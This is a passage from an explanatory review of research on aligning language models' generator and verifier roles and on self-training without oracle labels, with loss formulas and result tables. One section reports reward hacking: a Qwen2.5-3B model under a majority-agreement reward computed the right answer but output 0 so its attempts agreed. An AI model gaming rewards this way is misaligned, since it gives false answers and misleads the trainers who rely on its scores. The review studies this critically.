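They measure consistency by the correlation between these scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

Their training method, also called RankAlign, takes two candidates, *w* and *l*, where the generator clearly prefers *w*. It then trains the verifier to prefer *w* too, by minimising

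loss = −log σ(β[log *p*(Yes | *w*) − log *p*(Yes | *l*)]),

where β controls how strongly the difference counts. With β = 1, if the verifier gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for *w* and 0.6 for *l*, the loss is 1.10. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is 0.41.

RankAlign raised the correlation by 0.318 on average across models and tasks. (The paper's abstract describes this as closing the gap by 31.8%, which isn't quite the same thing.) For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

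| Task | Correlation, before → after | Generator's score for right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.76 → 0.94 | 19.4 → 22.1 |
| Finding a synonym in context | 0.58 → 0.77 | 17.9 → below 1 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.06 → 0.60 | 79.0 → 52.9 |
| Trivia | 0.19 → 0.57 | 52.8 → 9.6 |

The generator's score is 100 if the right answer is always its most likely one, and 50 if the right answer always comes second. The paper calls the loss of accuracy mild, which is fair for category names and for the Llama models it tested, but not for Gemma on trivia. In that case, the share of right answers that the verifier accepted also fell, from 64% to 40%. A different cut-off between "Yes" and "No" might recover some of that drop, but the generator's loss doesn't depend on the cut-off. The training targets only the verifier's prompts, but it can also make the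 generator worse because both roles use the same weights.

The improvement partly carried over to reworded prompts. Training on one pair of prompts for category names raised the correlation for three other pairs from 0.54–0.78 to 0.77–0.92.

The loss uses the generator's own preferences, not correctness labels. But on trivia and last-word prediction, all the candidates were correct answers taken from the datasets, so correctness labels still helped determine which candidates were used, though not how they were ranked.

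### Correcting for common answers

A correct answer can have low probability under the generator just because people seldom say it, so ranking answers by that probability is flawed. Helium and oganesson are both in the noble gas group, but a model asked to name a member will output "helium" far more often. A verifier trained to copy the generator's ranking would learn to rate oganesson as less likely to be correct.

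Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this and reverse the direction of training, so that the generator learns from the verifier. They start with an idealised model that may be unsure which answers are valid but always follows its beliefs. If asked for a right answer, it never gives one that it thinks is wrong, and if asked for a wrong answer, it never gives one that it thinks is right. Let *p*_V be the probability it assigns to answer *y* being valid. Its chance of giving *y* as a right answer is then

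*p*_G = *p*_V · *A*,

where *A* is how often it would choose *y* if it believed *y* to be valid. Its chance of giving *y* as a wrong answer is

*p*_G′ = (1 − *p*_V) · *B*,

where *B* is how often it would choose *y* if it believed *y* to be invalid. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

*p*_V / (1 − *p*_V) = (*p*_G / *p*_G′) · (*B* / *A*).

A common word should have both a high *A* and a high *B*, so its frequency largely cancels out. The method treats *B*/*A* as 1 and scores each answer by

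*s*(*y*) = log *p*_G(*y*) − log *p*_G′(*y*).

Suppose a model says "helium" 30% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.3% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. If the figures for "oganesson" are 0.1% and 0.001%, both answers have a ratio of 100 and get the same score. Nobody can measure *B*/*A* directly, but the ranking is still right if *B*/*A* is the same for every answer to a question.

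For two answers to the same question, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻, where the verifier prefers *y*⁺, training minimises

loss = −log σ(*s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻)).

Further terms in the training objective train the generator on answers known to be right and the verifier on correct verdicts. The training data therefore did rely on an oracle. Unit tests labelled the programs, and rule checks and a model judge labelled the instruction-following answers. The researchers also discarded pairs in which the verifier's preference contradicted a label.

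Using the corrected score removed some of the disagreement without any training. When Gemma-2-9B judged examples of categories, the correlation between the two roles rose from 0.32 with raw probabilities to 0.48 with the corrected score. Training raised it to 0.74, about the same as RankAlign's 0.75. On instruction-following, the new method reached 0.63, well above RankAlign's 0.30 and the untrained model's 0.36.

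The generator also became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On programming problems, the chance that Gemma-4-31B ranked such a pair correctly rose from 73% to 94%. Ordinary training on the labels reached 85%, so the extra term seems to have helped. But for Qwen-3.5-9B, ordinary training did better, at 94% compared with 89%. These tests use fixed sets of candidates, and the paper doesn't show that the model gives better answers after training.

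### Training only on judging

Models can also be trained to judge their own solutions correctly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests whether this practice also makes them better at solving. The researchers trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps on a set of mathematics problems. They rewarded one version only for right answers and the other only for right verdicts on its own solutions. Each batch for the second version had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Both versions depended on an oracle, because the labels came from reference answers.

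The solving scores below are averages over six problem sets, including MATH-500 and two years of AIME. The models judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Solving, after solving practice | Solving, after judging practice | Judging, untrained | Judging, after solving practice | Judging, after judging practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
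| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Training on solving barely changed the smallest model's judging and made the middle-sized model's worse. The paper concludes that learning to solve does not improve judging, but the largest model's judging improved by 4.4 points after training on solving, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training on judging.

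The main comparison also omits the untrained models' scores, so the benefit of training is hard to see. A separate test with majority voting includes them for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, the model scored 52.2% untrained, 54.2% after solving practice and 55.2% after judging practice. On OlympiadBench, the scores were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%. Judging practice therefore improved solving by only about three points, and solving practice, which it had matched in the main comparison, improved it by one or two.

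It is less clear that either kind of practice helped the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The model scored 70.9% after practice at solving problems and 74.7% after practice at judging solutions. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.5% for the untrained model, though that paper's settings may have differed.

A likely reason for the transfer is that a model often has to work through a problem to judge a solution to it, so practice at judging includes some practice at solving. The reverse isn't true, because a model can learn to solve problems without ever rejecting a finished solution. The models trained to judge also seemed better at catching errors as they worked. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter models partial solutions containing planted mistakes, the version trained to judge reached the right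 answer more often.

If this asymmetry holds for larger models, standard training will keep making models better at solving problems while their judgement of finished solutions lags behind. Adding judging practice could correct this without reducing solving ability. Alternating between the two kinds of practice produced average solving accuracy 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than solving practice alone. Judging practice adds work, since the model has to produce solutions before it can judge them. DeepSeekMath-V2 applies a similar idea at a much larger scale, rewarding a model for assessing its own proofs accurately.

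### How both roles can become wrong together

A model can become more consistent by correcting its mistakes or by approving them. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. If researchers keep only the answers the verifier accepts, 60% of them are still right. Training on these answers and verdicts teaches the model to give and approve the wrong answers along with the right ones. Its consistency rises, although the filter has added no information about which answers are right.

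Some methods train a model without a verifier by having it answer a question several times and rewarding each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under idealised conditions this drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. A model that starts with a 45% chance of the right answer and a 55% chance of one particular wrong answer would end up always giving the wrong one.

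Early in training, such rewards can still help, because a model's most common answer is often right. But in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward suddenly jumped during extended training while accuracy on new problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows how a model can exploit the reward. After 846 training steps, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel. Because all its attempts agreed on 0, it received the full reward. This model would probably have scored as very consistent on a paraphrase test.

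Encouraging a model to keep trying different answers only partly solves the problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if this encouragement treats all answers alike, it can keep the right answer among the model's samples but can't make it more common than a wrong answer that is already ahead. Moving the right answer ahead requires other information about which answer is right.

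### Why progress levels off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model what happens when a model repeatedly trains on the best of its own answers. Their measure is uncertainty, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to an answer. *U*_s is the average uncertainty of single answers, and *U*_v is the average uncertainty of answers the model has selected from several attempts. They assume that the difference between the two drives learning:

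d*U*_s/d*t* = −α*E* and d*U*_v/d*t* = −β*E*, where *E* ≈ *k*(*U*_s − *U*_v) − *b*.

Here *t* is training time, α and β are the rates at which the two quantities fall, and *k* and *b* are constants. If α is larger than β, single answers catch up with selected ones and learning slows down. The solution is a curve that flattens out exponentially:

*U*_s(*t*) ≈ *U*_s,∞ + *C* · e^(−*k*(α − β)*t*),

where *U*_s,∞ is the final level and *C* is the total fall.

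For example, suppose *U*_s starts at 100 and *U*_v at 80, with α three times β and *b* equal to zero. Every time *U*_v falls by 1, *U*_s falls by 3, so they meet at 70 and learning stops. If *U*_v again starts at 80 but *U*_s starts at 90, they meet at 75. In this model, a larger initial gap therefore leads to a better final result for the same starting *U*_v.

In experiments with small Phi and Llama models, uncertainty followed such curves closely over ten rounds. This is only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, since a flattening curve with adjustable constants will fit many processes that slow down. Song and colleagues had also found that the benefit of filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Low uncertainty isn't the same as accuracy, as the model that always answered 0 shows, but here accuracy did improve. Phi-4-mini went from 30.3% to 45.1% on competition mathematics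 without an oracle in its training data, although these scores are for the training questions.

Sun and colleagues then replaced some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-training alone, this raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it barely changed Phi's accuracy and lowered Llama's by 0.8 points. Using the outside answers early or late made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 still got about 40% of the competition problems wrong.

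### Self-judged data compared with an oracle

Qi and colleagues measured how much performance drops when a model's own verdicts replace an oracle's. They used puzzles in which each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out which from what the characters say. A program can check any solution, and adding characters makes a puzzle harder.

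Google's Gemma 3 models attempted each training puzzle eight times and judged every attempt 16 times. An attempt was labelled right if enough verdicts approved it and wrong if enough rejected it. The models were then trained to prefer the attempts labelled right. In another version, they revised rejected attempts in response to their own criticism, and each training pair consisted of a rejected attempt and its accepted revision. In the oracle version, the labels came from the known solutions. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

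| Model | Untrained | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With revision, the 12-billion model achieved 87% of the improvement an oracle gave, the 4-billion model 72%, and the smallest model none. The second column gives the best of four cut-offs for labelling an attempt, and the other three made the smallest model worse. These results fit Qi and colleagues' conclusion that self-training needs a minimum ability, but three sizes of one model can't show exactly where that minimum is.

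The smallest model's verdicts were barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 51% on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy was only 55%, with a false acceptance rate of 42% and a false rejection rate of 48%. The untrained models did this poorly even though checking a solution to these puzzles takes very little computation. The 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts were apparently still good enough to learn from, since its balanced accuracy was 72% after one round of training.

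Each further round brought a smaller gain. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. When an oracle supplied the labels in the second round instead, accuracy rose to 53.2%. The paper reports a lasting gap of 8 to 13 points between self-judged and oracle training, but the 13-point figure compares one self-judged round with two stages of training that used an oracle. After one round of each, the gap is 5.9 points.

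Self-judged data was no less useful on harder puzzles, relative to oracle-judged data. For the 4-billion-parameter model, one round of training with its own verdicts gave 54% of the improvement from an oracle's verdicts on puzzles with two or three people, and about two thirds on larger ones. But accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people reached only 17.5%, compared with 21.4% after one round with the oracle. Better labels for easy puzzles are therefore not enough to teach this model to solve the hardest ones.

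Self-training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 13 points over three rounds, but coverage with 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy also rose, from 75.8% to 78.3%, while coverage stayed at about 94%.

Gains were also small when the training material included open-ended questions, such as proofs and scientific problems. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on problems involving tables, and got no better on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the verifier can't reliably tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one. They couldn't test this directly because many questions had no answers that a program could check. Increasing the number of self-judged pairs from 5,000 to 20,000 helped, but doubling that to 40,000 brought little further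 improvement and slightly lowered accuracy on two tests.
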